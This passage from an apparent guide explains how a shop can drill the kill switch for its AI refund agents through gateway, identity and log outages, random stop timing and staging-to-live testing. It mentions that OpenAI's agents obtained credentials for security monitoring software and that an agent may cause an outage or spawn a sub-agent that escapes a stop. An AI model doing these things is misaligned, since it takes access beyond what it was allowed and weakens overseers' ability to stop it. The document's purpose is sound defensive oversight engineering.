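The shop may have to stop its agents during an outage, so it should repeat the drill with parts of the stop path disabled. In each case, it has to decide in advance whether to halt every agent, including healthy ones, or let them keep running with less protection.

Suppose the tool gateway is down. If the agents can reach the payment service only through the gateway, all refunds stop. If their program bypasses the gateway during an outage, customers still get their money, but the shop cannot block a wrong payment. Microsoft's specification follows the first approach for permission checks, requiring that an action be refused if the check itself fails. Its kill switch lacks this protection, and a failed callback can leave the agent running. The drill should therefore test whether any payment bypasses the gateway while it is down, and whether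 the employee can still end the processes without it.

The earlier formula for deciding when to stop an agent helps here. If a misbehaving refund agent would lose £4,800 in an hour without a working stop, and halting refunds for an hour costs £20 in staff time, halting is worthwhile once the chance of misbehaviour in that hour exceeds 20 / 4,820, or about 1 in 240. During planned maintenance, the risk for an agent with a good record may be lower than that, and the shop could reasonably keep it running. An unexplained outage is different because the agent may have caused it. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring software. The shop could also decide separately for each tool, so that order look-ups continue while payments wait.

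A slow identity service, which issues and revokes credentials, raises a similar problem. When the payment service can't check whether a token is still valid, it can accept the token, which lets a stopped agent keep paying, or refuse it, which halts every agent. A compromise is to accept tokens for one more minute, and only for small payments. The drill can delay the identity service's replies by four minutes to test whether the procedure waits for revocation before it ends any process. If it does, the whole stop takes four minutes longer, so the steps should run at the same time. A slow revocation inside the toolkit's callback would also exceed the five-second limit.

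If the log store is unavailable, the refund agent should not start a payment, because nobody could reliably reconcile an unrecorded payment afterwards. A stop must not wait for a log entry, though. The stop procedure can save the entry on the operator's machine and send it later. The code in Microsoft's tutorial reads the history of kills from the switch itself, so the shop should check whether that history survives a restart of the program.

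To test what happens when the operator is absent, the shop can have the on-call employee ignore the page. At two wrong £40 payments a minute, ten minutes without an answer cost £800 and an eight-hour night costs £38,400, whereas a false alarm only makes some customers wait until morning. The gateway should therefore block payments automatically if neither the employee nor the deputy answers within ten minutes. The shop also needs somebody who can lift the block. The toolkit has a circuit breaker, which cuts an agent off after repeated failures, but in the preview only a person can reset it, so a brief fault at 2 a.m. could stop refunds until someone comes to work.

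### Many stops at random moments

The result of a drill depends on what the agents are doing when the stop order comes. They may be waiting for the model, passing work to each other or sending a payment, and they do these things at different times on each run. A stop that always comes five minutes into the same task might never interrupt a payment, which is why the plan calls for a random moment.

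Even random stops can miss a short, dangerous moment. If a payment is in flight for 1.5 seconds of every 30, each stop has a 5% chance of interrupting one. The chance that 30 random stops all miss is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. The shop should therefore also run some drills in which the test program stops the agent just after it sends a payment request.

An average doesn't show how slow the worst stops are. Suppose 30 drills had a median of 6 seconds from order to last effect, but the three slowest took 70, 110 and 240 seconds. A typical stop allowed at most one more wrong payment, but the slowest allowed eight, worth £320. The shop should report the median, the slowest times and the number of stops that missed the 60-second target, then look for the cause of each slow stop. For instance, the refund agent may have started a new sub-agent just after the procedure listed the processes to end.

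If all 30 drills meet the target, the true failure rate could still be close to 10%, by the 3/*n* rule. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 clean drills. At 20 minutes each, 300 drills would take 100 hours, or ten hours on ten copies of the system. A program can give the order in nearly all of them, since they test the machinery. Drills with employees are slower and more disruptive, so the shop will run fewer of them and should report their response times separately. It should also vary the requests and the load, because drills on a quiet system show little about how the switch performs on a busy one.

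### In a copy or in the live system

Chaos engineering's founding principles favour testing on live traffic, but guidance for agents is more cautious. AWS tells customers to restrict the templates for its fault-injection service to non-production systems. Bernstein's developers rule out injecting faults during a real customer's run. Google's *AI in SRE* warns that an AI agent's wrong action in a live system can disrupt services immediately, and that the damage can spread further and faster than it would from a human operator's mistake.

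AWS also says that a staging environment shared by several teams catches new faults sooner, while one set aside for chaos tests limits the harm when testers try something unfamiliar. The shop could run its ordinary drill in the shared environment after every change to the agent. It should run drills with a broken stop path in the separate one, because slowing a shared identity service would interrupt other teams' work.

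A drill in the copy can't test everything, because the copy's tokens may have different lifetimes, its payment service may respond faster than the real one, and its supervisor program may have different settings. Once the drill passes reliably in the copy, the shop should stop one healthy agent in the live system while it handles a few low-value refunds, with no injected fault. The first attempt should be a graceful stop during office hours, with an employee ready to finish the refunds by hand. This leaves the hard stop untested on live payments, which is reasonable until the shop has shown that it can reconcile an interrupted payment.

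The six cyber security agencies' guidance supports rehearsal but does not set a schedule. AWS advises operators to run failure tests automatically whenever the agent's behaviour changes, block the release if the agent handles failures worse than before, and review the test scenarios every quarter.

No public survey appears to count kill-switch drills, so there is little evidence on how many operators do any of this. VentureBeat's *AI agents are quietly generating chaos engineering failures enterprises don't track yet* asserts that most mature engineering organisations have invested in chaos engineering, including game days, when staff rehearse a failure, but such a programme may never have involved stopping an agent. A business that relies on another company's agents should therefore ask how many drills the company has run, how many failed and how long the slowest stop took.
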